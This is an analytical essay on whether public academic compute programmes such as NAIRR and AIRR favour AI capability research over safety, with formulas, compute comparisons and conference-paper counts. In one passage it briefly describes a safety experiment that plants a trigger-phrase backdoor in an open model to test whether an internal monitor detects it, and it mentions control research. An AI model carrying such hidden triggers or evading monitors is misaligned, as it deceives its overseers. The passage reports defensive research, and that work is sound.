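# Whether giving academics more compute advances AI capabilities faster than safety

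## Background: academic compute and differential technological development

Public compute programmes give researchers free or subsidised time on the chips that train and run AI models. Governments and foundations fund these programmes because few universities can afford many such chips, while the companies behind the leading models buy or rent them by the hundred thousand. The main American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), and the British one, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), are both growing.

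An official deciding whether one of these programmes should buy another few thousand chips has to judge whether the research is worth the price, as with most scientific equipment. Someone is also likely to ask whether the purchase makes AI more dangerous on balance. Some of the people who get the chips will make AI systems more capable or cheaper, and others will work on keeping those systems from doing harm. If the first group gets much more out of the extra chips than the second, the programme could leave the world less safe even if every project in it is good science.

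### Compute and the research that uses it

Compute means the chips, and time on them, that researchers use to train, run and study AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Programmes usually allocate access in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one chip for one hour. The entry-level route in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call from the UK's national research funder, UKRI, offers each project up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, enough to keep four or five chips running continuously for that time.

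A fast chip does more computing in an hour than a slow one, so people who compare experiments often count arithmetic operations, or FLOP, instead of hours. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second.) The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. In 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a conversion rate of about 7.5 × 10^14 operations a second for an H100. At that rate, a full entry-level British grant on H100s would come to about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Going by CSET's figures, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took more than 750 times as much.

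Capability research is work that makes AI systems more able, cheaper to train or run, or easier to improve. In Britain, for example, UKRI backed two university-led labs with £60 million in June 2026. According to WebWire's *UKRI launches two AI research labs to stay ahead in global race*, one lab will build open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways for AI to learn without vast centralised computing power. This work counts as capability research even if neither lab trains a record-breaking model. A published method that gets more out of a modest chip may well get more out of a large fleet of chips, and the frontier labs (the companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far) can read it too.

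Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. A small project might train an open model to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, then test whether a monitoring tool that inspects the model's internal activity can detect the change without being given the phrase. This would take a few GPUs for a few days. Some funders now set compute aside for such work. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* reports a five-year pledge from October 2026, which the company will provide as computing capacity rather than cash.

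### Why the order of arrival matters

The worry about academic compute rests on the idea of differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, a survey of threats that could end human civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But governments and funders have some power over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. Bostrom advised holding back the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies."

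His examples came from outside AI. In biotechnology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless they were made by responsible countries, in which case they could widen those countries' lead over potential enemies.

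If a dangerous AI capability is four years away and the safeguard against it is six years away, the world will be exposed for 24 months. A compute programme that brings the capability forward by 3 months and the safeguard by 12 cuts the exposure to 15 months. A programme that brings the capability forward by 12 months and the safeguard by 3 extends it to 33. Both programmes speed up AI, but by this standard the first helps and the second harms. In general, if extra compute brings the capability forward by *a* months and the safeguard by *b*, the period of exposure changes by *a* − *b* months.

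Speed still matters somewhat in itself. When *a* equals *b*, the formula gives zero, which matches Bostrom's neutral case, but the formula covers only safeguards that researchers can invent sooner with more chips. More compute does not speed up legislation or the training of inspectors, so if the capability and the technical safeguard both arrive a year early, the people who write and enforce the rules have a year less to prepare.

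In 2002 Bostrom included superintelligence on his list of technologies to promote, which complicates citing him against academic compute. He granted that superintelligence was dangerous, but thought humanity would have to face those dangers eventually and that getting it early would help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. Differential technological development gives funders a reason to compare when technologies would arrive, but it doesn't specify which ones to speed up or slow down, so people who accept the principle can disagree completely about AI.

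Twenty years later, an Oxford working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), restated the principle for policymakers. It drew on climate policy, where governments have deliberately advanced low-emission technologies sooner than the market would have. The paper focuses on relative timing, and recommends delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes. It names government research funding as a place to apply this. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), renamed the idea but kept its substance.

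Sandbrink and colleagues also say that the principle is useful only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and someone can change its timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. The effects of academic compute are harder to foresee than those of some other technologies. A funder who pays for a vaccine knows roughly what the money will produce, but a GPU can run safety or capability experiments equally well, and the funder finds out which it will run when the applications come in.

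### What academics have

Most academics have very little compute. In an April 2024 survey published in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), the typical university AI researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Hardly any used commercial cloud services, and 85% of respondents had no budget for them, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026).

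Access to compute varies widely around the typical figure. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports an earlier survey of language-technology researchers, some of them in industry. In that survey, 62% of participants had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people with more than 100 each had 85.6% of all the GPUs in the sample. About 57% had been unable to run an experiment because they lacked computing resources. National programmes only partly reduce this inequality. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national resources between 2014 and 2023.

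NAIRR began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot under the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office. CSET added up the capacity of the machines that six federal laboratories and computing centres had offered by that April and got 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. This total overstates what AI projects could use, because most of the machines were already busy with other science. AI projects got about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is one server, often with several GPUs). CSET converted this into 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving out 750,000 hours that weren't assigned to a particular machine.

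All the machines together, running at full capacity, could do that much work in about ten days. It is as much as 135 H100s could do in a year, or roughly 15% of the computing that went into GPT-4. One supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5% of the capacity, and its operators planned to shut it down in October 2024. CSET's estimate therefore describes the pilot's first months and is a poor guide to what NAIRR offers now.

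In newer official figures, NSF reports over 800 research projects since 2024 and more than 25 private-sector partners; Allen and Taufer, whose count includes educators, give about 900 teams. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre that will turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* lists tasks including a national portal, user support and coordination among the organisations that supply the machines. The award pays for running the service, not for buying chips. A separate $100 million programme for state and regional hubs, which NSF announced in August 2026, does aim to widen access to compute.

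AIRR is more centralised, and its hardware is easier to count. It opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI at Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn at Cambridge. Those numbers had not changed by April 2026, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). The government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Zenith in place of Dawn, and the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* dates Zenith's early-access service to August 2026. Zenith appears to be the upgrade described in insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026), which was meant to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful.

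The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, repeats a January 2025 promise to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, with an extra £1 billion. Narayan puts total spending on public compute at up to £2 billion over the same period, including a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*, Stan (2026) reports a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan from June 2026 and a 2030 date for the supercomputer. Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 billion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) puts the new money for a national AI supercomputer at £750 million. These sums probably overlap, so adding them together could count some of the money twice.

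Universities are AIRR's heaviest users but share it with companies. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an evaluation done for the government by the consultancy London Economics. The evaluation counted 414 projects from 43 universities. Capacity met demand during the period studied, but the consultants saw signs of strain as further allocations rolled out, particularly to start-ups through a state venture fund. Adding chips to a public programme doesn't always give academics more compute.

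Foundations are also funding new capacity. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has awarded $334 million to the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre, NCSA, for a system named Garnet (NCSA, 2026). It should open in mid-2027 to researchers in many fields, from astrophysics to AI.

### The distance to the frontier labs

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best current estimates of how much compute the companies have. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025 (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to running finished models for users.

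| Pool of compute | H100 equivalents | OpenAI's 2025 fleet is larger by a factor of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical academic, April 2024 | 4 GPUs, often weaker than an H100 | over 400,000 | *$100K or 100 Days* |
| NAIRR pilot at full capacity, April 2024 | about 5,000 | 350 | CSET |
| Isambard-AI, April 2026 | about 5,400 | 320 | Narayan |
| Twenty Isambard-AIs, a rough guide to AIRR in 2030 | about 109,000 | 16 | Narayan |
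| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1 | Epoch AI |

The ratios are rough. In the two Isambard-AI rows, each chip is counted as one H100. CSET also compared chips on 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) normally uses 8-bit. The gaps are wide enough that a factor of two either way changes little.

The fourth row needs the most care because it compares British capacity in 2030 with an American company's in 2025. Twentyfold growth in five years is about 1.8-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and looked likely to do so again in 2026. Epoch AI doubts that the leading labs can sustain this pace for long, because they would start to hit the limits of world chip production. But their growth would have to slow a great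 deal before AIRR stopped falling further behind. The same article puts OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 at $50 billion, a rate that would equal the whole Garnet grant in under three days.

Academic compute can matter even though it is a small share of the total. An additional 5,000 H100s would be about 0.6% of what OpenAI alone had for research and training at the end of 2025. But a method that works on four GPUs, whether a safety technique or a training trick, can go on to work on a million, and Allen and Taufer note that academics under tight constraints have often developed ideas that later scale. The hardware gap makes it unlikely that a university will train the world's most capable model, but that model could still use ideas from academics.

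### The two positions

Supporters of wider access mostly argue from fairness and the health of science. Stuart Feldman, the president of Schmidt Sciences, says that scientific ambition shouldn't depend on whether a team can secure computing power. Frank Würthwein, who directs the NAIRR operations centre, expects wider access to produce discoveries that would otherwise stay out of reach. Allen and Taufer worry about who gets to do research, and point out that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while Epoch AI identified none from academia. The task force that planned NAIRR warned that unequal access narrows "the breadth of ideas incorporated into AI innovations." There is also a safety argument for wider access. CSET describes the NAIRR pilot as meant particularly for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and as support for research that private companies may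 neglect. If companies will build powerful systems regardless, outsiders with no product to sell may be the most likely to study how those systems fail, and they need chips to do it.

The opposing position rests on a well-known principle but has no comparably prominent advocate. It applies differential technological development, as set out by Bostrom and by Sandbrink and colleagues, to university compute. Safety is a small part of published AI research, so most new compute seems likely to go to making AI more capable or cheaper. Academics publish what they find, so frontier labs can take the best of it and run it on hundreds of times as many chips as universities have. Cheaper methods also put strong AI within reach of people the labs would never have served. On this view, a general-purpose compute programme, however well intended, brings dangerous capabilities forward by more than safeguards.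 A sceptic of this kind needn't want universities to have fewer chips, and the same principle would favour Nvidia's compute pledge, because it is for safety research alone.

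## How to tell whether extra compute favours capabilities or safety

People who say that academic compute advances capabilities "faster than safety" can mean at least three things. Some mean that the extra chips produce more new capability research than new safety research (the absolute measure). Others mean that capability research grows by a larger percentage than safety research (the proportional measure). Others mean that a dangerous capability comes forward by more months than the safeguard against it, so that *a* − *b* is positive (the timing measure). A grant that favours safety on one measure can favour capabilities on another.

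Suppose the world does 100 units of AI research a year, 95 on capabilities and 5 on safety, and a public compute programme pays for one more unit every year. Real programmes are smaller, but this size makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose also that the dangerous capability is four years away and the safeguard six, as in the earlier example, and that each arrives sooner in proportion to the research done on it.

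| Use of the extra unit | New capability research against new safety research | Growth of capability research against safety research | Period of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to safety | 0.80 against 0.20 | 0.84% against 4% | 2.4 months shorter |
| 20% to safety, but more research can't hurry this safeguard | 0.80 against 0.20 | 0.84% against 4% | 0.4 months longer |
| 4% to safety | 0.96 against 0.04 | 1.01% against 0.8% | 0.1 months shorter |

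All three grants fail on the absolute measure. The grant in the middle row passes on the proportional measure but fails on timing, while the one in the bottom row passes on timing but fails on the proportional measure.

### The case for counting absolute amounts

The absolute measure is the easiest to apply. It needs only the marginal safety share, the fraction of the new compute that goes to safety research, and a grant fails the measure if that share is below half. It suits people who think time is the scarce resource. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) rejects researchers' defence that their work advances alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) more than capabilities. He thinks most work defended this way does more harm than good, because it uses up years that some safety research needs.

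But a programme that added 5 units of safety research and 6 of capability research would also fail, even though it would double the world's safety research and increase capability research by only 6%. Most people who worry about AI risk would probably support such a programme.

People might still disagree about how much capability research one unit of safety research makes up for. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (MATS, 2023) gives one estimate. MATS trains AI safety researchers, and critics had complained that programmes like it also turn out people who go on to do capability research. MATS replied that one more of its typical scholars working on safety makes up for 5 to 10 more typical capability researchers, because most capability researchers work on things of little consequence and safety has more easy problems left. If one unit of safety research makes up for *w*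 units of capability research, a grant does good on balance when its safety share is above 1/(1 + *w*), which is 9% to 17% on MATS's estimate. However, MATS was comparing researchers rather than compute, and was defending its own programme.

### The proportional test

Let *S* and *C* be the world's existing safety and capability effort, *x* the new compute in the same units, and *m* the marginal safety share. Safety research gains *mx*, so it grows by *mx*/*S*. Capability research gains (1 − *m*)*x* and grows by (1 − *m*)*x*/*C*. If a unit of new compute is as productive as a unit of existing effort, and neither kind of research helps the other, safety grows faster when

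*m*/*S* > (1 − *m*)/*C*.

The size of the programme, *x*, has cancelled out. Multiplying both sides by *SC* gives *mC* > *S* − *mS*, and collecting the terms in *m* gives

*m* > *S*/(*S* + *C*).

The right-hand side is safety's present share of all the effort, which is 5% in the example. A grant that put 94% of its compute into capability research and 6% into safety would therefore pass, because it would raise that share slightly. Similarly, adding a 20% salt solution to a 5% one makes the mixture saltier, even though most of what you add is water.

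The proportional measure makes sense if safety has to keep pace with capabilities, so that a world with twice the capability research needs about twice the safety research. It is also fairly practical because a funder can estimate *m* from applications and usage records without forecasting when any advance will arrive. But it sets a low bar for mixed grants. It treats 1% more safety research as offsetting 1% more capability research, and in the example, 1% is 0.05 units of safety research but 0.95 units of capability research. One unit of safety research therefore offsets 19 units of capability research, about two to four times the rate that MATS was willing to claim.

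Nobody has a reliable worldwide figure for *S*/(*S* + *C*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) gives an estimate for Anthropic alone, which covers 13 to 20 July according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the whole world divided its compute as Anthropic did that week, the threshold would be 6%. Anthropic emphasises safety more than most AI companies, so the worldwide share may well be lower.

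Labelling research as safety or capabilities is the weak point, because plenty of research is both. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a lab should divide its chips, Gan (2026) notes that compute is easy enough to count but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Gan adds that Anthropic's 6% figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

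Vague labels distort the proportional test less than one might expect, as long as the same labels apply to the grant and to research worldwide. Suppose a strict reader rejects half of the work labelled as safety research in both. The threshold drops from 5% to 2.5% and the grant's share drops from 20% to 10%, so the grant still passes by a factor of four. The test becomes unreliable when a funder labels work more generously in the grant than worldwide, which could easily happen if applicants have a reason to call their work safety.

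Consistent labels don't help with safety research that itself makes models more capable, so the formula needs a separate spillover term for it. In Gan's model, the most useful thing to find out is whether safety work also advances capabilities. A regulator who has to fix the split of compute in advance can end up with a catastrophe risk 5.9 percentage points above the lowest achievable. Answering that question would remove all of that excess risk, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would remove none of it.

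### Unequal productivity

An extra 1% of compute may not raise progress by the same amount in both fields. Suppose it raises safety progress *k* times as much as it raises capability progress. The condition becomes *km*/*S* > (1 − *m*)/*C*, and the threshold becomes

*m* > *S*/(*S* + *kC*).

With the same 5 and 95 units, the threshold is 2.6% if *k* is 2, 9.5% if *k* is a half, and 34% if *k* is a tenth.

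*k* should reflect only differences in how the two fields respond to more chips. People often argue that each extra hour of safety research does more good because the field is neglected. That may be true, but the formula already accounts for neglect through the small *S*, so raising *k* for the same reason would count it twice. If every hour of safety research, old and new, turned out to be twice as valuable as people had thought, neither the percentage growth nor the threshold would change.

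There are guesses, but no good measurements, of how much research progress responds to compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, 10% more compute with the same staff gives about 4.4% more progress. If safety research follows the same rule, *k* is 1 and nothing changes.

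Gan's assumptions are less favourable to safety. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of compute, but that only half of safety learning does. The other half continues without dedicated chips, for example as a lab learns from watching its deployed models. On these assumptions, 10% more compute gives 4.9% more capability progress and 2.4% more safety learning, so *k* is about a half and the threshold in the example nearly doubles.

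AI may lower *k* further as it takes over more of the research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, mainly because they have clearer feedback signals and depend more on engineering than on new insights. Its author spent about a week on the question and asked readers to take the answer lightly. Still, the reasoning seems sound for today's benchmarks, so a careful funder would want a grant to clear the basic threshold by at least a factor of two.

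### How much safety is enough, and when

The timing measure is closest to what a worried funder cares about, because harm depends on which safety methods exist when a dangerous system is built. It also requires the most guesswork, including about what counts as adequate safety.

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes a curve showing how much investment in safety is needed to avert the danger at each level of capability. The curve flattens out for problems such as noisy signals, where people can keep using a solution (error-correcting codes) with little further investment. It keeps rising for problems such as computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. The proportional measure suits a curve on which the required ratio of safety to capability investment stays constant. If the requirement rises faster than capability, safety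 research can grow by a larger percentage than capabilities research and still fall behind. If researchers need to solve the problem only once, all that matters is whether they solve it in time.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the race between capability and safety as a game between two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has gone above it. Even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can go, both firms racing at full speed remains a stable outcome. A funder who helps a safeguard arrive sooner therefore can't assume that the labs will respond by slowing down.

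The timing measure also depends on how far off the safeguard and the capability are. In the table's simple arithmetic, growing a field by 1% cuts the time remaining by about 1%. The safeguard is six years away and the capability four, so the same percentage growth saves one and a half times as many months on the safeguard. This lowers the threshold from 5% to 3.4%, so the grant with a 4% safety share passes on timing.

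That arithmetic almost certainly overstates the number of months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that uses half its compute for capability research and needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Giving research one more percentage point of the lab's compute, a 2% increase in research compute, shortens that time by 0.11 months, or about three days. If the time fell in proportion to the added compute, it would shorten by more than ten days. A small addition doesn't change the date much because returns to compute diminish and the lab's stock of chips is already growing quickly.

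#### Safety research that needs capable models

Some safety research can't start until there is a suitable model to study. One commenter replying to Soares gives the example of interpretability, the attempt to understand what a network is doing by looking inside it. Researchers can interpret most of the patterns learned by a large network trained on photographs, but not those learned by a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. If capability research produces the models that safety researchers need, it also brings the safeguard forward, and *b* should get some of the credit that goes only to *C* under the proportional test.

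This is a fair point about AI development in general, but it gives limited support to university capability research. Companies will train large models whether or not academics get more chips, and academics can study the ones that companies release. The argument supports GPU-hours for running and probing existing models much more than for building better ones. Soares also worries that once truly dangerous models exist, there won't be much time left to study them.

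Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives a related argument for waiting, which is that people are nearsighted about distant risks, so early research may tackle the wrong problem or one that others would have solved anyway. He thought specific research at that time might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. But the median expert he cited expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, and the case for waiting weakens as that date gets closer. Ord also thought flexible resources largely avoid this problem, and chips are flexible because a programme can move its GPUs to a new safety problem as soon as someone identifies it.

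#### Safety research that can't be hurried

Soares bases his case on a toy model in which aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, and the steps within each piece must be done in order because each depends on the one before. If the AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A discovery that brings it two years closer leaves too little time, even if it also completes all 900 years of the parallel work.

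The middle row of the table is a mild version of this. Safety research grows almost five times as fast as capability research, but the safeguard that matters can't arrive any sooner, so the grant does harm that no proportional test will detect.

How much this matters depends on what the critical safeguard is. Commenters on the post said its examples come from mathematics and theory, where progress is unusually sequential, while engineering can speed up a lot when more people work on it, as it has in wartime. Soares's side replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it. Another commenter noted that capability research has sequential parts too, so an academic project that speeds up only the parallel parts may not bring dangerous AI any closer.

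The line between the two kinds of work can also move. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) describes research as limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the ability to divide up and coordinate the work. Teams of AI agents loosen the second limit by letting one project make good use of more compute at once. For academic compute, *b* should probably include only safeguards that depend on running more experiments, such as better tests for hidden behaviour, and not a theory of alignment that might need decades of thought.

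### A model of compute prices

Free chips are an extreme form of cheap chips, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out what cheaper compute does to safety when AI developers compete. In their model each actor buys compute at a given price and splits it between performance and safety. Two formulas describe what the compute produces:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

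safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* and *B* stand for how good the actor is at each task, and α and β stand for how strongly each responds to compute. The important term is θ. When θ is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe, so spending on performance reduces safety.

Each actor's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. An actor's safety figure is its odds of not causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means a four-in-five chance of avoiding one. In the main version, any actor can cause the disaster, and every actor then suffers a loss. An actor that wins without a disaster gets a prize worth 1. Each actor chooses how much compute to buy and how to split it, given what the others are doing. Jensen and colleagues searched by computer for the combinations in which no actor would want to change its choice.

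If an actor doubles both kinds of compute, its performance rises by a factor of 2^β and its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, each output rises with the square root of its compute. With θ at 0.5, doubling both kinds of compute then raises the odds of avoiding disaster from 4 to about 4.8, and the probability from 80% to 83%. With θ at 2, the odds fall from 4 to 2.8, and the probability from 80% to 74%.

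The same condition settles what happens in the race. Among identical actors, a lower price of compute raises safety only if α is greater than θβ, that is, only if safety has the higher returns to scale. Otherwise cheap compute makes everyone less safe, because performance outruns the effort to control it. (One sentence in the paper's introduction states this the wrong way round, but the abstract and the formal claim agree.)

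Jensen and colleagues then considered a subsidy that makes compute cheaper for only one of two actors. A small subsidy can reduce safety, for much the same reason as a general price cut. But a huge one makes disaster almost impossible, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured actor can spend its compute on safety instead of performance. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. An actor that valued better AI for its own sake would keep improving performance.

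Subsidising the more careful actor isn't reliably safer either. If two actors disagree about how bad a disaster would be, helping the more worried one can lead the other to cut corners to keep up, and the worried one may not be able to make up for that. Subsidising the less worried actor was better in many of the cases tested. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look very promising, and that discounts for passing a safety audit would probably work better.

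These results come from testing many combinations of numbers rather than from proofs. The model leaves out researchers' time and the entry of new competitors, and nobody has measured θ for real AI systems.

### What carries over to universities

The results on subsidising one actor mostly don't apply to universities. Universities aren't trying to win the prize, so a lab has no reason to cut corners because a university got more chips. Jensen and colleagues say their reasoning doesn't cover an actor who cares only about safety. Start-ups on public programmes such as AIRR are a partial exception, since they do compete. Jensen's summary suggests that subsidising a laggard is generally worse for safety than subsidising a leader, because it makes the competition closer. But OpenAI's fleet is hundreds of times the size of Isambard-AI, so a start-up using part of Isambard-AI is unlikely to put OpenAI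 under much pressure.

The two production formulas carry over better, because universities publish, and a published result can improve every lab's *A* or *B* at once. If the labs keep buying and splitting compute as before, their safety odds change in proportion to *A*/*B*^θ. If know-how also grows by the same percentage as research effort, the grant with a 20% safety share raises *A* by 4% and *B* by 0.84%, which improves safety as long as θ is below about 4.7. Here θ plays the same role as 1/*k* in the proportional test, so the harder it is to keep capable systems safe, the larger the safety share a grant needs. A general efficiency gain, such as a cheaper way to train any model, is closer to a price cut for everyone, and its effect depends on whether α is greater than θβ.

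But labs could respond to better academic safety methods by putting fewer resources into safety, and so take some of the benefit as extra performance. In the model, an actor who thinks safety takes few resources to achieve puts fewer into it.

Open publication could slow the race between labs, but that depends on the labs themselves publishing. In Gan's model, three competing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, against 69 months under a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research adds. When a university publishes a capability result instead, all the labs can use it, and each can still use its own private research to get ahead of the others.

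## What academics do with compute, and what they do with more

To apply the proportional test, a funder needs to know the marginal safety share, the fraction of new compute that would go to safety research. NAIRR and AIRR publish how many projects they support and describe some of them, but neither seems to report how much of its GPU-hours goes to safety, capabilities and everything else. Funders therefore have to estimate the share from what researchers publish now and from a few studies of how research changes as compute grows.

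### Safety's share of published papers

The most complete count, from July 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

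The yearly share of safety papers has risen quickly, from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure covers ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS, which takes place late in the year. Between 2023 and 2025 the conferences' yearly output grew by 5,630 papers. Safety papers accounted for 643 of that increase, or about 11%, which is higher than their 6.1% share of all papers in 2025 because the share was rising.

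Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), which means resisting inputs designed to fool a model, and red-teaming (286), which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Some of the topics that most worry safety researchers are nearly absent. Only nine papers are about control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to, and only five are about models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

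The share of papers that counts as safety research depends heavily on how the reader defines it. Alignment training, for example, includes methods that also make a chatbot more useful, and researchers studied adversarial robustness long before capable chatbots existed. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the mix of subfields in 2026 matched the mix over the whole period.

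| What counts as safety research | Papers since 2019 | Share of all papers | Implied share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight, monitoring, control, deception, dangerous-capability tests and deliberately misbehaving models | 320 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Every subfield except alignment training and adversarial robustness | 1,573 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| All 17 subfields | 2,328 | 4.2% | 8.3% |

The 1.1% is probably too low, because several of those topics barely existed before 2023.

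A funder could also define safety more broadly. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, counts research on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. That includes explainability, bias, fairness and the testing of deployed systems, most of which are in other classes in the July count. ETO's definition would almost certainly put the safety share of the same conference papers above 8.3%. But ETO's totals don't show how much higher it would be, because they cover all English-language AI articles in its database. ETO calls its numbers estimates and says that people with a narrower idea of safety may have different research in mind.

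Most safety papers come from outside the organisations that specialise in the subject. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available full text had a confirmed link to a safety group, training programme, company lab or funder on a prepared list. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links. This is mildly good news for a general compute programme, because ordinary applicants seem to bring some safety projects without a specialist funder behind them.

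The count includes papers from companies, which don't need public compute, but this probably matters little. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so removing all three would cut the safety total by at most 10%, and it would remove many of their capability papers too. The choice of venue may matter more, because the count excludes workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so some borderline papers will be misclassified, and nobody scored the papers for relevance to catastrophic risks.

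For a compute programme, though, the most important gap is that paper counts don't measure GPU-hours. If the average safety paper used half as much compute as the average paper on anything else, safety's 8.3% share of papers would amount to only 4.3% of compute.

### What the other papers are about

Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many tasks, and they include the language models behind chatbots. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found 5,889 papers about foundation models among the 34,828 that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. These papers grew from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024. About three-quarters of them had a senior author from a university.

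Almost half of the papers (47.4%) mainly offered a new algorithm, such as a different model architecture or training method. Another 31.7% were empirical studies of existing models, and 1.5% were software toolkits. The remaining fifth or so should be datasets and benchmarks, the only other category. These categories don't cleanly separate safety research from capability research. A new way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests counts as an algorithm, and so does a form of attention (the step in which a language model relates words to each other) that needs less compute. But safety papers made up only 1% to 4% of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in those years, so most of the algorithms must have been capability research.

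Only 13.3% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, in which it learns from a huge general dataset. Another 36.1% adapted or analysed models after that stage, and 48.7% dealt with running finished models. Pre-training papers used significantly more GPUs than the others. Papers on security, a category that overlaps with safety, tended to use fewer GPUs than other papers, but Hao and colleagues couldn't rule out chance.

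The median paper used four GPUs and the mean was 46, because a few projects used far more. In the researchers' survey of 229 first authors, the median project lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for that long would use about 11,800 GPU-hours, so an entry-level British public grant of 10,000 GPU-hours is roughly enough for one ordinary paper.

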